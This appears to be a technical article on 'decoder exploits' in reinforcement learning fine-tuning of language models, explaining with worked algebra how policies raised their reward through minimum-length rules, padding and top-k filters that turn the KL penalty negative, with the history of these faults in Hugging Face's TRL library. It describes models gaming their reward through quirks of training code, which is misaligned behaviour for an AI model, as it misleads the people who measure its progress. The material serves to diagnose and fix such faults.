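# Degenerate decoding under reinforcement learning fine-tuning: how language models exploit generation and response functions

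## How generation code becomes part of what the model is trained on

Degenerate decoding under reinforcement learning is a family of training faults in which a language model earns reward by exploiting the software that generates and cleans up its text, without the text getting any better. Given some text, a language model only produces a probability for every token (a word or a fragment of a word) that could come next. Separate code picks tokens from those probabilities, decides when to stop and passes the result on. In ordinary use this code affects only what a reader sees, but in reinforcement learning it also affects the model, because training makes high-scoring outputs more probable and every output goes through the code before it is scored. Documented cases run from image captioning in 2016 to reasoning models and agents in 2026.

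Fine-tuning by reinforcement learning starts from a model that already writes fluently. The model writes responses, a scorer rates them, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights (its internal numbers) to make responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. In the best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback, the scorer is a reward model, a second model that has learned to score responses from pairs that people compared. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, rebuilt such a system from scratch for summarising Reddit posts and listed more than 20 implementation details. Several of them concern only where a response ends and what fills the space after it. For reasoning tasks, a checking program often replaces the reward model, but Lambert points out in *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*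 that the rest of the loop stays the same.

### One rollout, from prompt to weight update

A language model might be trained to continue the prompt "This film was" with a favourable review. The model being trained is usually called the policy, a rule that gives each possible next token a probability. A rollout is one response that the policy generates during training to be scored. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (Zhu, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) sets out the standard formal picture. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the only effect of an action is to add that token to the end of the text. The response receives a single score, when it finishes or reaches a length limit.

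For each token in its vocabulary, the policy first computes a logit, a number with no upper or lower bound. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum, so that the probabilities add up to one. In an invented example, only four tokens can follow "This film was": "great" with a logit of 2, "dull" with 1, "long" with 0, and the end-of-sequence (EOS) token, which marks the response as finished, with −1. The column headed "Policy" gives the resulting probabilities.

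| Next token | Policy | Temperature 0.5 | Top-k, k = 2 | EOS token forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| great | 0.644 | 0.865 | 0.731 | 0.665 |
| dull | 0.237 | 0.117 | 0.269 | 0.245 |
| long | 0.087 | 0.016 | 0 | 0.090 |
| EOS | 0.032 | 0.002 | 0 | 0 |

The other columns show how a generation function may change these numbers. The generation function is the code that turns the policy's probabilities into a finished sequence of tokens. Temperature scaling divides every logit by a constant before the softmax, and a constant below one shifts probability towards the most probable tokens. A sampling filter removes unlikely tokens. Top-k keeps the k most probable tokens. Top-p, or nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of leading tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. With p at 0.9, it would keep "great", "dull" and "long", since "great" and "dull" add up to only 0.881. A minimum-length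 rule forbids the EOS token until the response is long enough.

Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022), in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, write all the filters as one procedure that chooses an allowed set of tokens, sets the probability of every other token to zero, and divides the remaining probabilities by their sum. The code draws each token from the resulting distribution, called the sampling distribution. Under plain sampling (temperature 1, no filter, no forbidden token), the sampling distribution is the same as the policy.

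Filters that remove unlikely words usually improve the text for a reader. Training heavily penalizes a model for giving almost no probability to a word that then occurs, so, as Hewitt and colleagues explain, models spread a little probability over every word. A long text sampled from such a distribution will sooner or later include a word that derails it. But filters can also remove reasonable words. After "My name", OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 gives "is" a probability of 0.96, so a top-p filter at 0.95 removes "was" and every other alternative.

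In the film example, the code draws one token, say "great", adds it to the text and runs the policy again. After it draws "fun", a full stop and the EOS token, the rollout is complete and reads "This film was great fun." If a length limit or a stop rule had stopped generation before the EOS token, the response would have been cut off.

Training code processes many responses at once in a rectangular array, so it fills the shorter rows with a padding token and keeps a mask that marks the real positions. Many pipelines reuse the EOS token as padding. Huang and colleagues advise against this because a mask that hides padding then also hides the genuine EOS token. As a result, during the supervised training that comes before reinforcement learning, the model never learns to end its responses.

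Next the code converts the tokens into a string and may trim it by stripping spaces, cutting at a line break, or deleting everything after a stop phrase, before passing it to the scorer. In the pipeline of Huang and colleagues, the reward model processes the whole response, but only its score at the EOS token counts. The code locates that token by finding the first padding token and stepping back by one. The reward model also outputs numbers at every other position, but these are meaningless because it wasn't trained on them, and they are almost always negative. In one response printed in the paper, the number at the EOS token is 0.65 and the number two tokens earlier is −1.83, so an indexing error of two tokens would replace a decent score with a bad one.

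The score, r, is not yet the reward. A policy that chases a reward model and nothing else can drift into text that scores well and reads badly. The usual recipe therefore keeps a frozen copy of the starting model, the reference model, and charges the policy for departing from it:

R = r − β · KL

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, and β sets how heavily the reward penalizes it. The *Training FAQ* for TRL, Hugging Face's open library for this kind of training, gives the total reward in this form. The code can't compute the divergence over all possible responses, so it estimates it from the sampled tokens. For each token, it subtracts the logarithm of the reference model's probability from the logarithm of the policy's, then adds up the differences. If the policy gives "great" a probability of 0.644 and the reference model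 gives it 0.400, the difference is 0.48. If the other three tokens of the review contribute 0.10, −0.03 and 0.05, the estimate is 0.60. With a score of 1.20 and a β of 0.05, the value in Huang and colleagues' runs, R is 1.17.

Although a single token can contribute a negative difference, as the full stop did, the expected total over whole responses cannot be negative if the tokens are sampled from the policy itself. That expected total is the KL divergence, which is never below zero. An average that settles below zero (a negative KL estimate) is therefore a sign of a fault somewhere in the code.

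The last step is the update. The advantage of a response, or of one token in it, is the amount by which it scored better than expected. The policy gradient, on which the algorithms below all build, moves the weights in the direction

average of [ advantage × gradient of log π(token | text so far) ]

where π is the policy's probability. Tokens with a positive advantage become more likely and tokens with a negative one less likely.

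*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO, which makes several updates from one batch of rollouts. After the first update, the policy differs slightly from the one that generated the batch. PPO therefore multiplies each advantage by an importance ratio, which is the token's probability under the policy being updated divided by its probability under the distribution that produced it. PPO also clips this ratio. At a common setting of 0.2, the objective stops improving once the ratio rises above 1.2 for a token with a positive advantage or falls below 0.8 for a token with a negative one. A second network, the value model, estimates the expected reward against which PPO measures the advantage.

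*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which does not use a value model. The policy writes a group of responses to the same prompt (64 in that paper), and each response's advantage is its score minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Four film reviews with scores of 2, 1, 1 and 0 get advantages of 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, and every token in a review gets that review's advantage. Because GRPO compares each response only with others in its group, it tends to need far more samples per prompt than PPO, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). GRPO also moves the KL term from the reward to the loss, the quantity that training minimises. Its estimate of the KL term cannot be negative for any token, so a negative average can no longer serve as a warning.

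Some newer recipes have no KL term. Lambert reports that GLM-5 and Kimi K3 were trained without a penalty for diverging from a reference model. In TMax, a recipe for terminal agents that he co-wrote, a small penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the final version sets the penalty's coefficient, β, to zero. According to Lambert, the designers of such recipes worry more about drift between the policy and whatever generated the samples.

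### Where the code can come between policy and reward

Zhu and colleagues' formal model has no generation function. Tokens come straight from the softmax, and the reward model scores exactly those tokens. Code that breaks either condition becomes, like the reward model, part of the environment in which the policy learns. The optimiser cannot distinguish reward due to a better review from reward due to a quirk of the trimming code. Code can break these conditions in three places.

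The distribution that the code samples from can differ from the policy. The policy gradient is correct when the tokens it averages over come from the policy. With the top-k filter in the table, the code samples "dull" with probability 0.269, while the policy assigns it 0.237. The importance ratio should therefore start at 0.237 divided by 0.269, or 0.88. If the code uses the policy's unfiltered probability in both the numerator and the denominator, the ratio starts at 1 and doesn't correct for the filter. The KL estimate has the same problem, because it compares the policy with the reference model on tokens sampled from the filtered distribution.

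A generation function can depart from plain sampling without causing harm if the rest of the code accounts for the difference. For instance, Huang and colleagues list a sampling temperature of 0.7. This matches the theory as long as the training code also divides the logits by 0.7 when it computes probabilities for the loss. The policy being trained is then the sharper distribution produced by that temperature.

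The text that the scorer marks can also differ from the text that the policy generated. Suppose the policy continues the film review with "great fun. Avoid it at all costs." and the trimming code cuts after the first full stop. The scorer marks only "great fun.", the advantage is positive, and the update makes all of the generated tokens more probable, including the deleted warning. Deletion can also be harmless. Huang and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's 2020 summarisation system always sampled 48 tokens, continuing past any EOS token, and then replaced everything after it with padding before scoring. In that case the discarded tokens came after the policy had ended its response, so deleting them does no harm as long as the update ignores them too.

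Even when the scorer receives exactly what the policy wrote, the loss may cover different tokens from the ones generated. If the loss mask excludes the EOS token, no update acts directly on the decision to stop. A mask that includes padding adds terms to the KL estimate for tokens the policy never sampled. The loss can also weight tokens unequally. GRPO divides each response's loss by its length, so a token in a long response carries less weight than one in a short response.

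### Decoder exploits and a test for them

A decoder exploit is learned behaviour whose extra reward depends on the generation or post-processing code and disappears when someone corrects that code. Researchers can test for one by freezing the policy, sampling from it plainly, scoring its full output, and checking whether the extra reward remains.

"Gain" has to mean gain in R, the whole reward, since a policy can profit from a faulty KL estimate while r stands still. It also has to mean gain over the starting model, with both models going through both versions of the code, because a change of decoder alters the text of any model, trained or not. Say that reward rises from 1.0 to 3.0 during training, as the training code measures it. Under plain sampling and full scoring, the starting model gets 0.6 and the trained one 0.7. Of a gain of 2.0, only 0.1 survives, and nearly all of the apparent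 progress was an exploit. If the corrected figures had been 0.6 and 2.5, the policy would have learned something real, and the training code would merely have flattered it a little. (The numbers are invented.)

Some faults in the code don't meet the definition of an exploit. For example, a badly built loss can push the policy towards long or short answers without raising R. Because there is no gain in R to lose, "bias in the update" describes this fault better than "exploit".

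Text that exploits the reward model passes the test, although nobody wants it, because it keeps its score under plain sampling. In two of Huang and colleagues' runs with one-billion-parameter models, the KL divergence reached about 50 and 85, and the policy began running words together, producing strings such as "Mybestfriendrecentlyblockedmeinsocialmedia". These runs had a higher R, but GPT-3.5, acting as judge, preferred their summaries to the human-written ones less than 20% of the time. Hugging Face warns that a policy optimising only the score may similarly fill its text with exclamation marks or emojis. Fixing this problem requires a better reward model or a tighter constraint on the policy, because repairing the generation function doesn't help.

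### Repetition in models that had no reinforcement learning

Language models can fall into repetitive loops without any reward training, although such loops can look like a decoder exploit. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) gave GPT-2 Large (762 million parameters) the openings of web documents and generated 5,000 continuations of up to 200 tokens with various decoders. They counted a text as repetitive if it ended with the same phrase at least three times in a row. Greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, produced 73.66% repetitive texts. Beam search, which follows several candidate continuations at once and returns the most probable, produced 28.94%. Plain sampling produced 0.22%, slightly less than the 0.28% in human writing.

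Holtzman and colleagues used the same model weights every time. They found a feedback effect in which each repetition of a phrase makes another repetition more probable, so greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, gets stuck in a loop. Plain sampling has the opposite weakness. Its texts were often incoherent and had a perplexity (a measure of how improbable the model finds each token) of 22.73, compared with 12.38 for human text and 1.50 for greedy decoding.

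These loops, like a decoder exploit, go away under plain sampling. But GPT-2 was not rewarded for looping, and no training update had reinforced loops that the decoder allowed. For a model trained with reinforcement learning, the useful comparison is with its own starting model under the same generation code. If the starting model loops just as often, reinforcement learning did not cause the looping.

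Researchers disagree about why models loop. Li, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Repetition In Repetition Out*, point to the training data. They found that degenerate output correlates strongly with repetition in the training text, and that dropping out attention to repeated words during training greatly reduces degeneration. Other researchers attribute looping to the trained network, particularly the attention components that copy earlier patterns. *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026) treats the matter as unsettled, partly because each causal experiment used a few models trained specifically for it with a single recipe.

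The problem has come back with reasoning models, which write long chains of working before they answer. *Circular Reasoning* (2026) describes loops that repeat a line of thought, which methods built to catch repeated strings miss. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested open models on competition mathematics and counted a response as looping if any run of 30 consecutive units of text appeared at least 20 times. With greedy decoding, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its responses, while QwQ-32B, the larger model whose solutions it had been trained to imitate, looped in 4%. A perfect imitator would loop no more than its teacher, so Pipis and colleagues attribute the extra looping to errors in learning.

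A simple calculation illustrates their explanation. Suppose that at some step the teacher moves the proof forward with probability 0.7 and restates a known fact with probability 0.3, and that the student cannot tell the right move from four wrong ones. The student fits the data best by giving each of these five moves a probability of 0.14 and restating a probability of 0.3. Greedy decoding therefore restates, then faces the same choice at the next step, which creates a loop. A higher temperature breaks most of these loops, but the students' responses stay longer than the teacher's because the underlying probabilities are still wrong.

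## A penalty turned into a reward: minimum length and padding in the TRL library

By October 2020 Leandro von Werra, who wrote the first version of TRL, had twice seen the KL estimate turn negative during training. The reward subtracts β times that estimate, so a negative value turns the penalty into a bonus. He traced both failures to the generation function, which came from transformers, Hugging Face's general library for running language models. The policy had learned to exploit features of that function, such as its padding tokens and its minimum-length rule. Von Werra described this in replies to users on TRL's issue tracker, whose comments Hugging Face has collected in a dataset.

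Von Werra's short account includes no training curves, sample texts from the failing runs, or figure for how far below zero the estimates went. A write-up of the project, Weights & Biases' *An Example of Transformer Reinforcement Learning*, confirms that PPO exploited the text-generation heuristics in transformers and says that plots of the log-probabilities helped the investigation. Readers can still verify the mechanism with a few lines of algebra.

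The failures occurred on the film-review task from the previous section, which Hugging Face's *Tune GPT2 to generate positive reviews* documents as it stood somewhat later, in release 0.1.1. The policy is the small GPT-2, already fine-tuned on IMDB film reviews. It receives the first few tokens of a real review and writes 4 to 15 more (the code sets the upper bound at 16 but excludes it). The score is a sentiment classifier's logit for "positive" on the prompt and continuation together. "This movie was really good!!" scores 2.56 and "this movie was really bad!!" scores −2.73. The KL coefficient β starts at 0.2. The failing runs may have used other settings, so the calculations below show how much reward the mechanism could give at these values, not what happened in those runs.

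### How a forbidden token makes the estimate negative

TRL estimates the divergence from the per-token differences in log-probability described earlier, an estimator that people often call k1. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* derives it for tokens sampled directly from the model in training. Suppose they come from some other sampling distribution μ. Write π for the policy, ref for the reference model, and KL(a, b) for the average of log a − log b over tokens drawn from a. Adding and subtracting log μ gives

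average under μ of [log π − log ref] = KL(μ, ref) − KL(μ, π)

Under plain sampling, μ is π, so the last term is zero, leaving KL(π, ref). In every other case, the last term reduces the penalty. It grows without bound as π gives less and less probability to tokens that μ keeps drawing, so the estimate has no lower limit.

A minimum-length rule produces a particularly simple μ. Each permitted token has probability π(token) / (1 − π(EOS)). Substituting this into the identity gives, for each position where the rule applies,

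estimate = KL(μ, ref) + log(1 − π(EOS))

Of the two terms, KL(μ, ref) depends only on the relative probabilities of the permitted tokens, which determine the generated text. The other depends only on the probability the policy gives to EOS, which the code will not sample. The policy can therefore lower the estimate without limit by changing that probability, while its reviews stay the same.

Suppose the reference model gives EOS a probability of 0.01 at every position, and the policy keeps all other tokens in the same proportions as the reference model. Each token drawn while EOS is forbidden (a forced token) then contributes log[(1 − π(EOS)) / 0.99] nats, where log is the natural logarithm.

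| π(EOS) | Estimate per forced token (nats) | Added to the reward at β = 0.2 | Over 16 forced tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | +0.009 | −0.002 | −0.03 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −0.68 | +0.14 | +2.2 |
| 0.9 | −2.29 | +0.46 | +7.3 |
| 0.99 | −4.60 | +0.92 | +14.7 |
| 0.999 | −6.90 | +1.38 | +22.1 |

A model can raise its reward much more easily through forced tokens than by learning to praise films. The classifier's scores for the very good and the very bad film differ by about 5.3, and six forced tokens at a π(EOS) of 0.99 add more than that to the reward. In the sample of 16 reviews that Hugging Face printed after a successful run, training had raised the mean score from 0.16 to 1.69, and two forced tokens would have added as much.

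The true divergence in the 0.99 row is +4.50, because plain sampling would draw EOS 99% of the time, with a log-ratio of +4.60, and something else 1% of the time, with a log-ratio of −4.60. The code only ever measures the second case, so its estimate is −4.60.

This policy clearly fails the test for a decoder exploit. Without the minimum-length rule, it ends 99% of its reviews before the first word and loses the bonus. With the rule, its reviews could in principle read exactly like the starting model's, but they are unlikely to stay that way because the bonus outweighs the sentiment score. If the minimum length equals the requested length, which the code draws at random for each response, the bonus ranges from 3.7 for 4 tokens to 13.8 for 15. Von Werra's PPO implementation rescales the advantages in each batch to a standard deviation of one, so this large random component leaves the sentiment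 score with only a small share of the signal.

### Which way the EOS probability moves

Hugging Face later described the problem in TRL's FAQ, but two versions of the entry contradict each other. In the version a user copied into a forum question, *Negative KL-divergence RLHF implementation*, the policy gives EOS a very high log-probability and every other token a very low one until the minimum length is reached. In the other version, the policy gives EOS a very low log-probability and the other tokens very high ones.

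The formula supports the high-EOS version. Lowering π(EOS) makes the permitted tokens slightly more probable than they were under the reference model, so the estimate rises. Even at a π(EOS) of zero, the effect is only +0.01 nats per token, and it is a penalty rather than a reward. According to the same FAQ entry, trouble generally arises when the policy's log-probability for the chosen token falls below the reference model's. That also requires probability to move away from the permitted tokens, and the minimum-length rule lets it move to EOS without EOS being sampled.

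One of von Werra's replies contains a similar slip. He wrote that the code sets the log-probability of EOS to zero, which would make EOS certain. Two days later he described the code as overwriting probabilities with 0, which forbids a token.

### Padding

Padding can distort the estimate even without a minimum length. Suppose a batch contains two reviews, one 5 tokens long and the other 15. The code adds ten padding tokens to the shorter row. If the trainer treats the whole row as the response, it adds log π(padding) − log ref(padding) to the estimate ten times, although none of those tokens was sampled from π. In the identity, μ puts all its probability on the padding token at these positions, regardless of π.

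If both models initially give the padding token a probability of one in a thousand after the end of a review, and the policy's probability then falls to one in a billion, each padding token contributes −13.8 nats to the KL estimate. At a β of 0.2, that adds 2.76 to the reward, so ten padding tokens add 27.6. These numbers are invented, but von Werra wrote of "astronomically small" values for tokens that the generation function sets manually. Nothing prevents the probability from falling this far, because the policy's predictions after the end of a review don't affect any text.

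The bonus also grows with the number of padding tokens, so once a policy gets the bonus, stopping early increases its reward. The policy samples the token that ends the response, unlike a forbidden EOS, so trial and error can reinforce it.

With padding, the policy gains by making the padding token less probable. GPT-2 has no padding token, and the film-review code uses EOS instead, so a policy exploiting both features would make EOS very probable before the minimum length and very improbable after the review had ended. The low-EOS wording in the FAQ would be correct for padding, but nothing in the entry shows whether that is how the wording arose.

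The fix is to leave padding out of the sum, which has to be done in the mask or in the response itself. The user von Werra was replying to, who was training a model built with a different library, had tried setting all logits after the first EOS to zero, but the log-probabilities there were still not zero. The softmax of equal logits is uniform, so every token in the vocabulary, including the filler, gets a small probability and a log-probability far below zero. A later version of the trainer, in Hugging Face's *ppo trainer*, instead cuts each response after its first EOS token before computing the log-probabilities. This removes the filler but keeps the EOS that the policy chose. Using EOS as padding is therefore safe at this point in the code, although Huang and colleagues' warning about supervised training still applies.

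### How training finds the bonus

The existence of the bonus doesn't yet explain how PPO learns to obtain it. Hugging Face's trainer computes the penalty with gradient tracking switched off and adds it to the reward as a plain number. The update never differentiates the penalty, so it has no term that favours making the forced tokens less probable. If anything, the immediate effect is to make them more probable, because a forced token that has just earned a bonus tends to have a positive advantage. The next bonus is then smaller.

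Von Werra reported where the runs ended up and left the path open. The algebra allows at least two, and they can work together.

Negative advantages are one way the probability of EOS can rise. When an update lowers the probability of a sampled token, the lost probability spreads over all the other tokens, including EOS. With a softmax, the average push on the EOS logit at a given position is −π(EOS) times the average advantage there. EOS therefore gains probability wherever responses turn out worse than the value model predicted, and because the code never samples EOS, it is never penalized for a bad outcome. An accurate value model would bring the average advantage at each position to zero and stop the drift, but at the start of training the value model is a newly added, untrained output on GPT-2. The push is also proportional to π(EOS), so it is fifty times stronger when π(EOS) is 0.5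 than when it is 0.01.

The other path is through earlier tokens, because PPO passes reward back to them. Suppose the policy gives EOS more probability than the reference model does after a full stop, where reviews tend to end. Forced tokens after a full stop then earn a bonus, and the full stop gets part of the credit. The policy learns to write full stops for the same reason it would learn to write "great". The user with the other library complained that his model produced too many full stops before EOS, which fits this explanation, though he later attributed his negative estimates to something else.

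Putting the same k1 estimate into the loss and differentiating it leads training to the exploit without having to find it by chance. When a minimum length is in force, the average gradient of log π − log ref over forced tokens is the gradient of log(1 − π(EOS)). Minimising the loss therefore lowers 1 − π(EOS), so every step moves probability onto EOS, the forbidden token. Under plain sampling, the gradient of log π averages to zero over tokens drawn from π, so the differentiated k1 term gives no restraint on average.

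When GRPO makes a single update per batch, the importance ratios all equal 1 and the advantages in each group average zero, so the value of the objective reduces to its KL term. The rewards affect training entirely through the gradient of the ratios, which is the gradient of log π(token) and does not vanish when a ratio equals 1. The objective's value and its gradient are easy to confuse. In a January 2025 comment preserved in Hugging Face's *trl metrics*, one of TRL's developers wrote out the objective for this case and concluded from its value that GRPO merely minimises the KL divergence.

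### Estimators that cannot go negative

GRPO's own estimator, usually called k3, avoids the sign problem by construction. With x = ref(token) / π(token), it is

k3 = x − 1 − log x

The logarithm of x is less than x − 1 except at x = 1, where they are equal, so k3 is zero when both models assign the token the same probability and positive otherwise. Under plain sampling, x − 1 averages to zero, which leaves the average of −log x, so k3 has the same expected value as k1.

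Hugging Face's older trainer uses k1 by default and offers three alternatives: the absolute value of the log-ratio, half its square, and a "full" setting that computes the divergence over the whole vocabulary at each position. The table applies all four to one forced token from the example, with π(EOS) at 0.99.

| Estimator | Value per forced token | Added to the reward at β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
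| k1 (log-ratio) | −4.60 | +0.92 |
| Absolute value | 4.60 | −0.92 |
| Half the square | 10.6 | −2.1 |
| k3 | 93.4 | −18.7 |
| Full vocabulary | 4.50 | −0.90 |

Only the full sum is correct. It gives EOS its proper weight whether or not the code is allowed to draw it, but it requires storing a probability for every token in the vocabulary (about 50,000 for GPT-2) at each position, instead of just one. k3 overstates the divergence about twentyfold, because the tokens it averages over still come from the wrong distribution. This error is in the direction that helps close the loophole.

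When used in the loss, k3 also pushes in the right direction. Its gradient is (1 − x) times the gradient of log π(token). In the example x is 99, so minimising k3 strongly pushes up the forced token's probability. Under plain sampling, however, this gradient averages to the gradient of KL(ref, π), which has the two models in the opposite order from the penalty that the formula was meant to estimate. The two divergences are nearly equal while the models are close, but differ more as the models drift apart.

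The model can't exploit this error when training uses no KL penalty. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* sets β, the KL coefficient, to zero for GSPO, a variant of GRPO that computes importance ratios for whole responses. With a minimum length, such a recipe would still train on tokens from the wrong distribution, but the error would no longer increase the reward.

### The controller and the warning

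In the film-review runs, a controller adjusted β to move the estimated divergence toward a target, which was 6 nats in the documented setup. It raises β when the estimate is above the target and lowers β when the estimate is below it. A strongly negative estimate therefore makes the controller loosen the penalty, as if the policy had stayed much too close to the reference model.

A smaller β weakens the incentive by reducing the bonus per nat, but it also weakens the penalty for real changes to the text, which the KL(μ, ref) term was still applying correctly. A more extreme probability can also offset the smaller β. If β halves, moving π(EOS) from 0.99 to 0.9999 restores the old bonus.

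The controller changes β slowly in any case. Under the usual rule, each batch changes β by at most 20% times the batch size divided by a "horizon". With batches of 256 and a horizon of 10,000, that is about 0.5% per batch. Over the run's 79 batches, a permanently negative estimate would lower β from 0.2 to about 0.13. Hugging Face notes that even the successful example had not reached its target divergence when training stopped.

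It is more useful to check the sign of the estimate. Hugging Face's trainer prints a warning when the average over responses drops below −1 and suggests checking the generation settings. With 16 forced tokens and no real change in the text, the average crosses this threshold once π(EOS) has risen from 1% to 7%, long before the bonus dominates. But a positive average is only weak evidence that the fault is absent, because real divergence can offset the forced tokens' negative contribution. If the text has moved 10 nats from the reference model and the forced tokens contribute −8, the logged estimate is 2, which looks healthy.

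A negative average doesn't identify the fault either. In the forum thread *Unstable PPO training*, a user reported an estimate of −5,529.82 and an average importance ratio above 2 × 10¹⁵. The user had tried other number formats, an explicit EOS setting and a minimum length, which can itself make the estimate negative, but nothing helped. Nobody established the cause, though the ratio narrows it down a little. A probability can't exceed 1, so for the average to be that large, some token in the batch must have had a probability below 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ when the trainer first computed it. Plain sampling would essentially never draw such a token. Either the generation code put it there, or the trainer computed its probabilities differently from the generation code, through a numerical error or a misaligned row.

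### respond_to_batch

To solve the problem, von Werra stopped using the library's generation function and wrote his own, `respond_to_batch`. He said he wanted full control over how the tokens were chosen. In the usage example on the early project page, *Welcome to Transformer Reinforcement Learning (trl)*, the function takes the model and the encoded prompt and returns the response tokens. The call doesn't specify a minimum length or a padding token.

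Plain sampling needs only a short loop that draws each token directly from the softmax and appends it to the text. The term that produced the bonus is then zero at every position. If the loop runs for the same number of steps in every row, all responses have equal length and need no padding.

A loop that runs for a fixed number of steps treats EOS as an ordinary token, so the model keeps writing after it. The KL estimate is still sound, because the policy did sample the later tokens, but the score may not be. The project page's example decodes the whole row into text before assigning a reward, so a scorer can give credit for praise that comes after the review has ended, which a reader whose software stops at EOS would never see. The policy also gets no benefit from stopping well, since stopping has no effect. These problems matter little for continuations of at most 15 tokens that are cut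 to a random length anyway, but they would matter for a summary or an answer, where part of the skill is knowing when to finish.

A bare loop that keeps nothing between steps is also slow, because it reprocesses the entire text for each new token. With a 5-token prompt and 16 new tokens, it runs the model over 200 token positions, compared with 20 for a version that stores intermediate results. With a 100-token prompt and 1,000 new tokens, the figures are about 600,000 and 1,100. In the film-review runs logged on Weights & Biases, the optimisation step took most of the time and generation came second, so there was little to gain from faster generation at that scale. In January 2021 von Werra called his function simple and invited users to fix its weaknesses and improve its performance.

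Another repair would have kept the minimum length and made the trainer account for it. If the code removes EOS from both models' distributions at the forced positions and rescales them before taking logarithms, the average becomes the divergence of μ from a reference model under the same rule. That divergence can't be negative, and is exactly zero in the worked example. But the trainer would need a record of which tokens the generation function had forbidden and where. Von Werra had deliberately kept generation and training as separate as possible. His trainer received a prompt, a response and a score, and recomputed the log-probabilities from the tokens alone. This made the library easy to use with any generation function, but gave the trainer no information about what that function had done.

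The reward can also be used to encourage a minimum length. The user with the other library was scoring outputs with BLEU, a measure of word overlap with a reference text, and von Werra suggested adding a term that penalises an EOS token that comes too early. The policy can still stop at any point but learns not to stop too soon. The later section on summaries covers penalties for a missing EOS, which work on the same principle.

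He also advised decoding greedily, which is harder to defend. Greedy decoding puts all of μ's probability on the policy's most likely token. If the reference model gives "great" a probability of 0.60 and the policy lowers it to 0.30 but still ranks it first, greedy decoding still picks "great" and the estimate is −0.69. A few days later the user reported that his negative estimates were gone, and he attributed them to a sampling misalignment caused by greedy decoding. But the KL estimate now ranged from 1.5 to 16, and sentence quality and reward kept falling. His model already scored between 90 and 100 on most of its training examples but about 19 on the validation set, so he and von Werra came to suspect overfitting.

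### The settings TRL recommended later

TRL eventually went back to the transformers generation function, with its extra features switched off. Hugging Face's FAQ recommends these settings for PPO:

| Setting | Value | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| `do_sample` | True | draws tokens at random instead of always taking the most probable |
| `min_length` | −1 | never forbids EOS |
| `top_k` | 0.0 | switches off the top-k filter |
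| `top_p` | 1.0 | switches off the top-p filter |
| `pad_token_id` | the EOS token | supplies a filler for models that have none |
| `max_new_tokens` | 32 | sets the longest permitted response |

The list includes the filters because top-k can also make the estimate negative, as the next section explains. The only restriction that remains is the maximum length. It stops generation without overriding any sampled token, so every token before the limit still comes from the policy and the expected estimate stays at or above zero. Hugging Face says problems are rare with these settings. Anyone who sees a negative KL estimate under other settings can return to these to check whether it persists.

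The settings only control how tokens are drawn, and the surrounding code can still add tokens the policy never sampled to the KL estimate. The film-review example in release 0.1.1 uses plain sampling and generates one response at a time, which avoids padding. It then takes the last n tokens of the output as the response, where n is the length it requested. If the policy stops early, this slice includes the end of the prompt. With a 6-token prompt, a requested length of 10 and an EOS as the seventh new token, the "response" consists of the last three prompt tokens followed by the seven new ones. The trainer appends this response to the prompt and counts the three repeated tokens in the KL estimate, although the policy never sampled them there. A policy that made such repetitions improbable would earn a bonus, just as it did with padding. Starting the slice at the end of the prompt, as Hugging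 Face's later trainer can do, removes the problem.

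## Top-k, top-p and temperature during training

The settings that Hugging Face eventually recommended for TRL disable top-k and top-p as well as the minimum length. Top-k and top-p block many tokens based on the policy's probabilities, so training can change which tokens are blocked, whereas a minimum-length rule blocks only the one token the programmer chose.

### A flat policy behind a top-k filter

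A filter raises the probability of every token it keeps, so the trainer's unfiltered probability for a sampled token is too low. Suppose that only four tokens can come next, that k is 2, and that training has made the policy much flatter than the reference model:

| Token | Reference | Policy | Policy after top-k | log(policy / reference) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.51 | −0.65 |
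| B | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.49 | −0.18 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.245 | 0 | +0.90 |
| D | 0.10 | 0.245 | 0 | +0.90 |

The true KL divergence is the average of the last column weighted by the policy's probabilities, which is +0.22 nats. But the code draws only A and B, and both have lost probability since training began. Weighted by how often the code draws each token, the average is −0.42. At a β of 0.2, the KL penalty should subtract 0.045 per token from the policy's reward, but it adds 0.085, or 1.35 over 16 tokens.

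The identity from the previous section explains the gap. For a filter, KL(μ, π) is minus the logarithm of the total probability that the policy gives to the allowed tokens, so

estimate = KL(μ, ref) + log π(allowed)

This case is a decoder exploit in the full sense, with the two terms at 0.25 and −0.67. The damage is barely visible in the filtered text, where A appears 51% of the time, compared with 62.5% for the starting model. Without the filter, the policy writes C or D at 49% of positions, compared with 20% for the starting model, and the bonus becomes a penalty.

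Top-p limits the error in the estimate much more than top-k does. The allowed tokens always hold at least p of the probability, so the estimate can't fall below log p, which is −0.05 for a p of 0.95. In the example, top-p at 0.95 would keep all four tokens and the estimate would be correct. Small errors still add up in a long response. With a β of 0.2, 1,000 tokens at −0.05 each add 10 points of reward. Top-k keeps the same number of tokens however flat the policy becomes. With a vocabulary of 50,000 and a k of 50, a nearly uniform policy gives the allowed tokens 0.1% of the probability, and log π(allowed) is −6.9.

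*Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees* (2026) defines min-p as keeping every token whose probability is at least a set fraction of the most probable token's. Like top-p, min-p usually keeps more tokens as the policy's distribution flattens. In principle, though, a policy could put nearly all its probability on tokens that min-p removes, by keeping every token except the most probable one just below the threshold.

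### Drift without a KL penalty

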